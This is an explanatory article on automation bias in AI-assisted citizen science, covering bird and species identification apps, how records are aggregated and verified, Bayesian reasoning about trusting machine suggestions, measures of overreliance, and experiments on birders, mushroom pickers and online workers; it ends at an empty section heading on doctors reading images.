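# Automation bias in AI-assisted citizen science

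## Citizen science, its AI tools and the meaning of automation bias

Citizen science is research in which members of the public collect or classify data. Volunteers report birds, plants and insects from the field, or sort images from telescopes and wildlife cameras. Many of them now use software that suggests an answer. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants and discounting evidence against it. A volunteer who does this can enter the software's mistake into a scientific database under their own name.

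On 4 July 2021 a birdwatcher in Enfield, New York, heard a song from the porch and ran Merlin, a bird identification app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. Merlin identified the bird as a worm-eating warbler, which is rare in the area, and so did BirdNET, another sound-recognition app. The birdwatcher went to look and thought it was a chipping sparrow, but the view was poor. Merlin's answer switched between the two species over the day, until the birdwatcher got a good look at a chipping sparrow singing. McGowan (2021), a Cornell Lab staff member who replied on the local mailing list, thought such reports were almost certainly of chipping sparrows. Several species there have similar trills that are hard for both experienced birders and the sound model to tell apart.

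The song and the sight of the sparrow were direct evidence, which is what the observer saw, heard, measured or recorded before any machine interpreted it. The warbler was a machine suggestion, meaning a name, label or interpretation that an AI system offers to an observer. This observer kept looking long enough to compare the two. Someone who had stayed on the porch would have had only the trill and the matching suggestions of two apps.

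### Where AI enters a project

Citizen science takes two main forms. In field recording, volunteers report what they find, with a place and a date. The Cornell Lab's eBird collects bird checklists, iNaturalist takes observations of any wild organism, and iRecord does similar work in the United Kingdom. In online classification, volunteers classify existing material, such as camera-trap pictures or images of galaxies. Zooniverse is the largest general platform for this. Fortson, Crowston and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science*, call the two activities data collection and data processing. Another volunteer can re-examine a doubtful galaxy image, but a doubtful bird has usually flown, and unless somebody photographed or recorded it, the direct evidence is one person's memory.

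In *Exploring the landscape of automated species identification apps*, Truong and Van der Wal (2024) report that citizen scientists supply more than half of the species records in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the world's largest repository of such data. They also estimate about 125 million downloads of natural-history identification apps. Users give these apps a photograph or a sound recording. The app converts any sound into a spectrogram (a picture of pitch and loudness over time), compares the image with patterns it learned from labelled examples, and returns one or more probable names.

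An app may suggest a species while the animal is still present. Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* explains that Merlin's sound feature analyses audio in three-second pieces and displays species in real time. iRecord makes its suggestions while the volunteer is creating the record. It shows the three highest-scoring names, with red for scores below 40%, amber up to 69% and green above that. According to Skinner and Hutchinson's *Image recognition in iRecord*, the app uses colours because it is risky to read the model's percentage as the chance that the name is right.

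eBird also checks photographs when the observer uploads them, and by then the observer has already entered a species. eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* describes a model that examines every picture but rarely interrupts. It displays an alternative only when it scores the reported species as confidently absent and another species, known from that region and date, as confidently present. This comes close to judging first, which means recording one's own answer before seeing the machine suggestion. (It is not judging first if the observer got the name from Merlin in the field.) An observer who still disagrees should keep the original identification, eBird advises, and add a note explaining why. That advice works as a simple precedence rule: a rule fixed in advance for which source prevails when observer and machine disagree.

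The people who check records after submission may also see machine output. iRecord's developers plan to show its verifiers what the classifier suggested and whether the recorder chose the same species, though verifiers will still make the decision. The iRecord app has logged its suggestions since March 2025, so the developers can see how often recorders pick a suggested name and what verifiers then do with it. This information would form part of a full provenance log, which records who or what supplied each part of an observation, when, and with which software version. The version matters because the tools change while people are using them. In July 2026, for example, iNaturalist (2026) moved the model behind its live suggestions from version 2.20 to 2.30.

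On Zooniverse, software mostly handles images in bulk. About a third of active projects use machine learning, according to Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework*. In some of them, the software removes blank pictures or roughly sorts the images before volunteers see them. In others, volunteers correct machine-assigned labels, examine unusual images the software could not classify, or supply the examples a model learns from. These uses carry different risks. Volunteers who correct machine labels see a suggestion every time, while those who classify presorted pictures may never see one. But if the software discards a picture with an animal in it, volunteers cannot correct the mistake because they never see the picture.

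Volunteers can also use their own AI tools. Zooniverse tells them not to use tools such as ChatGPT on its tasks without explicit permission. Burgess and Blickhan (2026), in *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse*, describe a survey with more than 1,400 responses in which very few volunteers reported using AI for classification. They ran the survey to frame workshop discussions, so it is weak evidence of what volunteers actually do. Where no such rule applies, an observer might ask a chatbot to write up a sighting. The result is an AI-mediated narrative, an account of an observation that an AI system wrote, completed or reshaped.

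### How single judgements become accepted data

On iNaturalist the observer usually proposes a name and other users add theirs. iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* lists the conditions for "Research Grade", the status that marks an observation as accurate and complete enough to share with data partners. The observation needs a date, a location, a photograph or sound, and a wild organism, and more than two-thirds of the identifiers must normally agree on the species. iNaturalist's *What are the Community Taxon and the Observation Taxon?* gives the arithmetic. In simplified form, the score for each candidate name is:

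score = agreements / (agreements + disagreements)

Disagreements include identifications of something else and those that accept the genus but explicitly reject the species. A name needs at least two identifications and a score above 2/3. Two people who agree produce a score of 2/2, which passes. If a third person disagrees, the score drops to exactly 2/3 and fails, and another supporter is needed to raise it to 3/4. The observer counts as one of these people, so one other person's agreement can be enough. The score does not depend on how people arrived at a name, so an observer and a second user who both accepted the app's suggestion produce the same score as two people who each worked through a field guide.

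eBird depends on filters and volunteer reviewers. Software compares every entry on a checklist with what birders would expect for the place and season, and sends the exceptions to a local reviewer, a process that Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources' *Data Guys* describes from the reviewers' side. The reviewer can accept the record or ask the observer for more evidence. Most records take seconds, the reviewer told 10,000 Birds' *An Interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird Reviewer*, though a tricky one can take far longer. A filter of this kind is well suited to catching a bird on the wrong continent. It is much weaker when the app's wrong name belongs to a common local species, because that entry may never reach a reviewer.

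Zooniverse collects several answers for each image. It tells volunteers that the researchers usually don't know the correct answer, so they combine the volunteers' answers into a single result, which Zooniverse calls aggregation. An image "retires" once it has the required number of classifications, according to Zooniverse's *Already Seen or Finished banners*. Aggregation relies on independent observation, in which each volunteer judges the image without seeing the machine's answer or other people's. Volunteers who work separately tend to make different mistakes, so the majority can still be right, but seeing the same wrong suggestion leads them toward the same mistake.

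Some projects give the software a vote of its own. Gravity Spy, whose volunteers sort bursts of noise in data from gravitational-wave detectors, uses a formula that appears in Zooniverse's *Gravity Spy Notes*:

W = (W₁ + … + Wₙ + p) / (n + 1)

Each of the terms W₁ to Wₙ is one volunteer's vote, spread across the categories according to that person's record of right and wrong answers. The term p holds the model's scores. The image retires when the largest value in W passes a threshold. The model's scores carry half the weight with one volunteer and a tenth with nine. That weight is known, but when a volunteer copies a machine suggestion, the formula counts an extra machine vote as human.

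### What automation bias is

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s, chiefly by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. It means relying on a machine's signal instead of looking for oneself. Mosier and colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a wording that Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) quote in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, their study of hiring software.

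In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka describes an experiment that shows automation bias. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to give an alert six times, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 against 84.

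None of these students was identifying wildlife, so the rates don't carry over to citizen science, but the two types of error do. A commission error is accepting a machine's wrong suggestion. Audubon describes one from a Michigan backyard, where someone reported a plush-crested jay, a South American species, based on a misidentification by Merlin. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not report it. Provencher (2022), a birder writing to a Connecticut mailing list, noticed that Merlin repeatedly failed to list rose-breasted grosbeaks singing loudly nearby. Provencher heard them anyway, but a beginner who copied the app's list onto a checklist would have made an omission error by leaving them out.

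In a set of records, commission errors lower precision, the share of reported detections that are correct. Omission errors lower recall, the share of real cases that observers detect. Researchers cannot see how much weight a person gives to a machine, so they measure overreliance, which is following the machine when it is wrong.

Other effects, such as anchoring, can look like automation bias. Anchoring is the tendency to favor the first answer one encounters, whatever its source. A friend's confident guess can anchor a birder, as can the birder's own first guess. If volunteers in an experiment are drawn to a wrong machine suggestion, the cause may be only anchoring. Researchers could help separate the two effects by telling a second group that the same wrong name was another volunteer's guess.

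Complacency is a failure to keep watch. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. A birder who is busy counting a flock and never checks the app's list against the birds in the trees is complacent. One who sees a sparrow clearly but still writes "warbler" because the app suggested it has discounted the evidence. Skitka treats both as possible routes to a commission error, and the record would look the same either way. She rules out the possibility that the students who used the aid were simply inattentive people, since those without it caught nearly all of the same events.

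Reasonable trust follows the tool's actual reliability. In iRecord's tests, the classifier's first suggestion was correct for 92% of moth images and 10% of liverwort images, so somebody who generally accepts its moth identifications and doubts its liverwort identifications is using it sensibly. Rejecting good advice is also a mistake, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach use the established term for it, disuse. Floyd (2025), in *Merlin Bird ID app*, an eBird reviewer's post to other Colorado birders, calls Merlin's accuracy "fantastic" and gives an example of checking it. Before sunrise, Floyd thought he heard a distant Brewer's sparrow, and Merlin suggested the same species. He went back to the recording, found the moment when the bird began to sing, and confirmed the species from the spectrogram. Cornell's own guidance, which Nakano reprints in *The power of suggestion*, similarly advises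 users to compare the recording with examples, consider range and season, and see the bird if possible.

### Why volunteers may differ from pilots and doctors

Research on automation bias developed in aviation and healthcare. There are several reasons to suspect that volunteers behave differently, but they don't all suggest the same difference, so they need to be tested in experiments on volunteers.

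Many volunteers have little training. A beginner who hears a trill may have nothing to compare with the app's answer, and so has less direct evidence to discount and is less likely to notice a conflict. The tool might also slow the learning that would help. Fortson and colleagues cite an experiment in which novice birders who used Merlin learned less about birds than those who used eBird. But experts can be complacent too, so skill does not necessarily protect people.

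Unlike pilots, who answer to an airline and a regulator, volunteers also have no formal accountability and face no penalty for misidentifying a sparrow. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both types, though this was a correlation among about 40 students. Volunteers may have even more ways to off-load responsibility, since they can leave the problem to the app, later identifiers or a reviewer.

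Interest in the subject could, however, reduce automation bias. People who give up their free time to look at birds may enjoy checking, as the Enfield birdwatcher apparently did. Respondents to the Zooniverse survey worried most about AI's effect on data quality, although people who answer such surveys may well be more careful than the average volunteer.

Volunteers often cannot check whether they identified a bird or classified a galaxy correctly, whereas a pilot often learns soon afterward that an instrument was wrong, and a doctor may get a laboratory result. Volunteers who rarely discover their mistakes have little chance to learn when to trust the software. Researchers have the same difficulty with ordinary project data. They cannot count how often people followed a wrong suggestion without knowing which suggestions were wrong, so they need recordings and images whose contents they have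 already identified.

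## When an observer should follow the machine, and how overreliance is measured

An observer can follow a machine without being biased. An app trained on thousands of recordings may identify a song more accurately than a beginner can, and a beginner who ignored it would make more mistakes. To judge whether someone gave the app too much weight, researchers need to know how much weight it deserved. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which specifies how far to change a belief given new evidence.

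### What Bayes' rule recommends

Suppose a bird must be either common species A or rare species B. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is:

final odds of B = prior odds of B × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

Before anyone considers this particular bird, the prior odds are how often B turns up at that place and season, divided by how often A does. A likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a piece of evidence if the bird is B, divided by the probability of getting it if the bird is A. A ratio above 1 favours B over A. The probability of B is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

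Suppose there is one B for every fifty As, so the prior odds of B are 1:50. The app labels a sighting B, which it does for 80% of Bs and 4% of As, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.04 = 20. The odds rise to 20/50, or 0.4, and the probability of B is about 29%. The observer then sees a wing mark that is nine times as likely on A as on B. Dividing the odds by nine lowers the probability of B to about 4%, so the observer should overrule the app.

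A fairly good app can be wrong in most of its reports of B because A is much more common. Among 5,000 As and 100 Bs, the app would report B for 200 As and 80 Bs, so only 80 of those 280 reports would be correct. Its recall for B is 80% and its precision is 29%.

Something similar happens with real records from unlikely places. When iNaturalist ranked 2.1 million dragonfly observations by how unusual their locations were, it sent the 223 most unusual to an expert, who found that 197 were misidentified. (These were mistakes of every kind, including some that may have had nothing to do with software.)

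The same rule can show that the observer should follow the app. Suppose A and B are equally common and the app again identifies the bird as B, but the observer has a vague impression that the song was more like A. If that impression is twice as likely with A as with B, its ratio is 1/2. The odds of B over A are then 1 × 20 × 1/2 = 10, so B has a probability of about 91%, and an observer who insisted on A would usually be wrong.

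A project may still want more than a high probability before it accepts a record. The British Trust for Ornithology (BTO) runs the Acoustic Pipeline, an online service that identifies animals in sound recordings. BTO's *Auditing recordings* tells users to accept an identification only if they can examine the recording and see for themselves why it is that species. Under this rule, the observer in the last example could not accept the identification. The rule excludes some correct records so that a person has checked the direct evidence behind each accepted record.

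Few people will do this arithmetic in the field, but a project can do it for them. Researchers have tested a Bayesian combination on bumblebee photographs.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An observer can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other for a given species. The birdwatcher in Enfield had two apps that both suggested a worm-eating warbler. If each suggestion had a ratio of 20 and the prior odds were 1:50, multiplying both would give odds of 8:1, or 89%. But both apps had analysed the same trill, so if one mistook a sparrow for the warbler, the other could easily do the same. In the extreme case where they always make the same mistakes, the second app adds nothing and the probability stays at the 29% given by one app alone.

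Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating advice as independent when it is partly based on information one already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who makes this mistake with an AI system's advice. Unlike a perfect Bayesian, this person can do worse on average after receiving an informative signal. The advice helps when the person and the AI share little information. When the overlap is moderate and the AI is weak, the person does better without the advice, because the harm from double counting the shared information exceeds the value of what the AI adds.

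This mathematical result concerns an idealised decision-maker, but it has some support in medicine. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes earlier work on radiologists in which a model that included this kind of neglect fitted their judgements better than several alternatives. Under the same model, the radiologists appeared to give the AI too little weight, so a person can double-count evidence and still underuse a machine.

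For a volunteer, the evidence most likely to count twice is location. Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, combine a photograph with its place and date like this:

P(species | image, place, date) ∝ P(species | image) × P(species | place, date)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The software multiplies the two terms for each species, then rescales the results to add up to one. The first term comes from an image classifier and the second from a model of where and when people have photographed each species. The formula assumes that the image and the location are independent given the species, and that all species are equally common overall.

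iNaturalist uses a location model in much the same way. In its 2023 tests, the top suggestion was correct 75% of the time from the image alone and 87% of the time with location added. iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* explains that, by default, users see only similar-looking species that the model expects nearby, unless there are none. The list on the screen has therefore already taken geography into account.

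Someone who sees a common species at the top of that list may think, "and it's common here, so it must be right." Suppose a blurred photograph fits A and B equally well, and location alone makes A the favourite by 50 to 1. If the observer counts the same local knowledge again, the odds become 2,500 to 1 with no further evidence. Observers can also discount a rare species twice. If the app has already reduced B to 29% because it is rare, an observer who marks it down again for rarity will put it below 1%.

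Local knowledge counts as new evidence when the app lacks it. In *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, a post on iNaturalist's forum, a user reports that for one plant genus in Sequoia National Park, the app was suggesting a species nobody had recorded in the park and omitting one with many records there. A visitor who knows the park's plants should use that knowledge. When iNaturalist introduced the model, another user pointed out that it treated migratory species as likely months before they would arrive, so the season was also worth considering separately. The nearby list also left out the correct species in about 6% of cases, so a volunteer who only picks from the list will sometimes have no correct option.

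### Reading a confidence score

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of all identifications with that score are correct. BirdNET's scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. According to *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024), they are unitless numbers that resemble probabilities. Higher scores generally go with greater accuracy, but the relationship differs between species, so a score of 0.8 may deserve quite different levels of trust for a wren and an owl.

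The score also depends on the settings. *Optimisation of passive acoustic bird surveys* describes a "sensitivity" control that changes how sharply BirdNET separates its scores, so two people could run the same recording through the same model and get different scores if they set it differently.

A project can address this by checking a sample of detections for each species and finding what share is correct at each score. The *BirdNET Guide* (2024) covers how to choose a threshold that gives predictions a stated minimum probability of being right. That threshold won't necessarily work elsewhere. In the worked example, the app's report of B was correct 29% of the time at prior odds of 1:50, but the same app's report would be correct 95% of the time at even odds.

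Adding location does not fix a badly calibrated sound score either. *Beyond Discrimination* (2026) combined location with scores from BirdNET and Perch, another sound classifier, and found that the sound scores needed correcting first.

### How experiments measure reliance

The measures below come mostly from research on medical staff and online workers, but they would work equally well for volunteers. Imagine that a volunteer identifies 100 photographs, each showing one of two species. The volunteer answers alone, sees a machine suggestion, and then gives a final answer, changing it only when the suggestion disagrees. The numbers are invented:

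| | Correct alone | Correct after the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right (80 photographs) | 56 | 72 |
| Suggestion wrong (20 photographs) | 14 | 8 |
| All 100 photographs | 70 | 80 |

The machine corrects 16 answers and spoils 6, which raises overall accuracy from 70% to 80% but doubles the errors on cases the machine gets wrong, from 6 to 12. A project might well accept these added errors in exchange for higher overall accuracy, but it should know about them.

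The simplest measure is how often the volunteer ends up agreeing with wrong advice. Here that is 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions, or 60%. This rate exaggerates the machine's influence, because the volunteer would have made 6 of those mistakes anyway.

Counting how often a volunteer gives up a correct first answer measures the machine's effect more closely. The volunteer was right at first on 14 photographs where the machine's suggestion was wrong, and gave up the right answer on 6 of them (43%). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise limits its main measures to cases where the person and the system disagree at first, because initial agreement doesn't clearly show that the person relied on the system.

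A volunteer could get a perfect score for resisting wrong advice by ignoring the machine altogether. Researchers therefore also need a score for following it when it is right:

rightly following = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers that met right advice = 16/24 = 67%

rightly rejecting = right first answers kept / right first answers that met wrong advice = 8/14 = 57%

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call these scores relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, ten used the first score and nine used the second. Someone who always follows the machine gets 100% on the first score and 0% on the second, and someone who never follows it gets the reverse.

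For answers that are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an observer estimates a flock at 100 birds, the app estimates 200 and the observer settles on 150, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. It would be 0.5 whether the flock had 100 birds or 200, so the measure shows how far someone moved but not whether they should have. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it also can't be calculated when the first answer and the advice are the same.

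In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, average accuracy and harmful switching rose together. Twenty-eight pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI system. With no time limit, their average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. By that test, participants abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong AI advice and corrected only 29 wrong ones after right advice.

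They report the 38 changes as an automation bias rate of about 7%, because they divide by all 560 judgements made with the AI. The same method would give the imaginary volunteer a rate of 6%, while dividing by only the 14 cases at risk gives 43%. Anyone comparing rates between studies has to check what each one divides by. The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may just be people giving different answers on different days.

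Separate scores for right and wrong advice can also show where an improvement comes from. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a mammogram experiment that also reports accuracy separately for the cases with planted wrong advice.

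To measure switching, researchers need to know a participant's first answer, and in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave one before they saw the advice. Merlin doesn't require birders to make their own identification before names appear on their phones. If recording an answer makes people more willing to defend it, these experiments will understate overreliance in the field. Researchers could instead compare people who see suggestions with a separate group who don't, but they would then learn only the average effect and not which answers the machine changed.

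### Whether deference is a mistake

Under all of these measures, following wrong advice counts against a person. The economist Jason Collins argues in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (2025) that this can be unfair. He discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice examples that matched this figure. In the main task, they reversed some of the AI's predictions, which left it 58.3% accurate. The researchers called it anchoring bias when workers followed the wrong predictions, but Collins thinks the workers were sensibly using what they had been told.

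Bayes' rule supports Collins. Suppose passing and failing are equally likely and the AI is equally accurate about both. A prediction of "pass" from an 85% accurate system has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If a worker's own reading of the data favours "fail" by 3 to 1, "pass" still has a probability of about 65%, and the worker should follow the AI. At the true accuracy of 58.3%, the ratio is only 1.4 and the probability of "pass" is about 32%. Following the AI is therefore the right decision for a worker who has only the 85% figure, even though the researchers, who know the true accuracy, can see that it is wrong.

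Collins also notes that in the second experiment, every change to the task that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall performance hardly changed. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) extends the complaint to studies with no working AI, where participants see answers that the researchers wrote. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI. If participants suspect that the AI is simulated, their behaviour may reveal little about how people treat a real tool.

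In a passage from their original paper that Collins quotes, Rastogi and colleagues defend the gap between stated and true accuracy as realistic, because real systems can also do worse than advertised on unfamiliar data. This is a fair point, and it applies to citizen science. *Optimizing BirdNET*, from the British Ornithologists' Union, reports noticeably worse results in Africa and Asia than in Europe and the Americas. A volunteer in Kenya who trusts an accuracy figure from Europe will follow too many wrong suggestions. But the fault lies in the information the volunteer received, so the remedy is a local accuracy figure rather than training to reduce bias.

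The objection doesn't apply to every experiment. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so once they had read one, no likelihood ratio for the automated aid could justify following the aid instead. The best defence of the students who didn't check the gauges is that checking took effort while they were busy with another task. That may be a reasonable excuse when a mistake does little harm, and many citizen science volunteers could offer the same one.

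Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a study can show bias only if participants have enough information to work out the best decision, at least in principle. Participants need to know how common each answer is, how the advice relates to the truth, and how the researchers will score them. Researchers should then compare each choice with the best one available on that information, rather than only with the truth. By this standard, an observer who follows the app when it is 91% likely to be right, and meets the one case in eleven where it is wrong, is unlucky rather than biased. Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 of 39 studies claiming to find flawed decisions gave participants enough information to support the claim.

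For bird identification, this would mean telling volunteers how often the app names species B when the bird is B, how often it names B when the bird is species A, and how common each species is in the test. The app's mistakes should be real ones. A researcher who plants extra mistakes can include them in the error rates shown to volunteers.

Kovach and colleagues show why it matters whether people know how accurate an AI is. They asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, and then to revise their estimate after seeing an AI's recommendation. About half were given details of the AI's accuracy. In both groups, people changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they had been nearly sure of, whereas standard Bayesian models predict smaller changes for people who are nearly sure. But Kovach and colleagues point out that there is no single correct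 Bayesian answer for people who knew nothing about the AI's reliability. Most users of an identification app know nothing about its reliability either.

Even a well-designed study can leave it unclear whether people relied on the AI too much or too little. Teams of people and AI often do better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet many of the errors in these studies come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They measure both against an ideal Bayesian decision-maker who sees the same information.

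Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that participants followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If volunteers behave the same way, a general warning to trust the app less would help them little, and they would gain more from learning which species it tends to confuse.

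## Experiments in which people receive wrong suggestions

Few researchers have deliberately given citizen science volunteers wrong suggestions and counted how many they accepted. Apart from the bumblebee study covered in a later section, the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which birders, students and members of the public looked at birds, insects or mushrooms with help from a fallible AI. Other experiments tested medical staff who read images and online workers who checked company reports.

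### Birds, insects and mushrooms

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) studied the participants who most resemble citizen scientists. (XAI, or explainable AI, is software that gives reasons for its answers.) The researchers recruited 136 people, some through Audubon Society mailing lists and a birding chat server, and others through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. A preliminary test divided the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

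Each person then identified twelve birds from photographs, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. The AI was an image classifier and its wrong answers were real errors, but the researchers picked photographs so that it was right on six and wrong on six. It was right on 86% of the 1,864 images they picked from, so these birders saw wrong answers far more often than they would have in normal use.

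The non-experts identified the species correctly about 7% of the time on their own and 43–46% of the time after seeing the AI's answers, depending on the type of explanation. Somebody who copied every AI answer would have scored 50%. The experts improved from 46–48% to 55–57%, which was also better than the AI alone.

Experts were better than non-experts at rejecting wrong advice, but they still accepted a lot of it. About half the participants were given an explanation consisting of the three photographs that the software had picked as most similar to the bird. When the AI was wrong and all three photographs showed the species it had named, experts who had been right at first kept their answer only 29% of the time, compared with 57% when at least two of the photographs showed some other species. Three matching pictures apparently made a wrong name look well supported. The other participants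 got written descriptions, whose accuracy made no clear difference to how well they resisted wrong advice. It also didn't matter whether the explanation used words like "definitely" or "might be".

Beginners in the study made too few correct identifications to show much about how often they abandon one. The results suggest that beginners adopt most of the identifications an app offers. This is reasonable if the app is good, but it means their records will contain nearly all of its mistakes.

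Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, add that people's cognitive styles affect how they use different kinds of explanation. That paper has the same six authors and number of participants, so it probably shouldn't count as separate confirmation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect explanations also left people worse at the task when they later worked without the AI. If the same is true of bird identification, an app's bad explanations could make a volunteer's records less accurate even when the volunteer isn't using the app.

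Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether people notice that a system is unreliable. Their 111 participants looked at 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a name and a highlighted area that supposedly showed the basis for the name. An entomologist had prepared the names and highlights by hand, and 21 of the 40 names were wrong. About half of the participants had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest, mostly computing students, knew little about it.

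The novices significantly overestimated how accurate the system was and trusted it more than the trained participants did. A beginner can evidently use a system without realizing that it is wrong more than half the time. The novices rated names rather than supplying their own, so the result can't be converted into a rate of overreliance.

Mushroom identification has higher stakes because a mistake can kill. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* summarizes three experiments that used a fictional app called Forestly. The app showed a photograph of a mushroom and a ranked list of likely species, with percentages and whether each species was edible. The predictions came from a real model that the researchers deliberately left weak enough to make mistakes. Participants imagined collecting mushrooms for a stew and decided whether each one was edible and whether they would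 pick it.

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment online with 410 people and reported it in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*. Participants who saw explanations of the AI's predictions made more correct decisions, but a short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The researchers had also expected people who knew more about mushrooms or AI to do better, but found no such effect. In the bird study, by contrast, expertise mattered a great deal. The difference may be because every mushroom in the test had a known look-alike, and a photograph leaves out the smell and texture that a knowledgeable collector would check.

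The second experiment was closer to fieldwork. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2023) reports on 328 visitors to an Austrian arts festival who walked through an artificial indoor forest, found model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. Explanations helped again. The third experiment, from *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared types of explanation among 501 people, and photographs of similar mushrooms helped most. These results combine right and wrong predictions, so they don't show how often the wrong ones misled people.

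Similar photographs helped mushroom hunters and misled expert birders, but the two findings are compatible. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* found that explanations worked particularly well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer. A photograph that doesn't match the suggested name gives people such a reason, while three photographs that all match it give them a reason to trust the name, whether or not it is right.

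### People who check an AI's answers

The largest experiment's task resembles that of Zooniverse volunteers who correct machine-assigned labels, though it did not involve wildlife. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 paid online workers in the United States checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that was correct "according to the AI", and the participant had to accept or reject the figure. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves rather than using a live AI, and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables.

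Everyone saw the same ten tables. The first three served to create an impression of the AI, and the researchers scored only the other seven, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. They assigned people at random to one of eight groups, which covered every combination of three conditions:

| Condition | Effect on the seven scored tables |
|---|---|
| People who rejected a figure had to type the correct one, or only had to reject it | With typing, people rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right; accuracy was 68%, against 66% without typing |
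| The first three suggestions were all right, or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| The most accurate 10% could earn a bonus of £0.75, or there was no bonus | No meaningful effect |

People who had to type a correction accepted more wrong suggestions, as one would expect if they were saving effort, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. So the extra work made people more likely to agree with the machine, but it didn't make them less accurate on this test. An app creates the same imbalance in effort if a volunteer can accept a suggested name with one tap but must search a long list to enter a different one.

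Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The half with less favourable attitudes caught more of the wrong suggestions. They also rejected more of the right ones, but were more accurate overall. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half, so the typical online worker may be closer to that half in attitude.

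This result does not show that projects should recruit sceptics. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the groups may explain it. Suspicion also helped on this test because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. A hypothetical sceptic who rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 30% of right ones would average 73% on these seven tables, while an enthusiast who rejects 65% of wrong ones and 20% of right ones would average 71%. With a tool that is right nine times out of ten, the sceptic would score about 71% and the enthusiast 79%.

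Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, and they did not collect people's answers before showing them the suggestions. They therefore measured how often people accepted a wrong figure, but not how often people would have been wrong without the suggestion. They also note that ten tables may be too few for tiredness to show, and that volunteers may differ from paid workers in motivation and bias.

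### Doctors reading images

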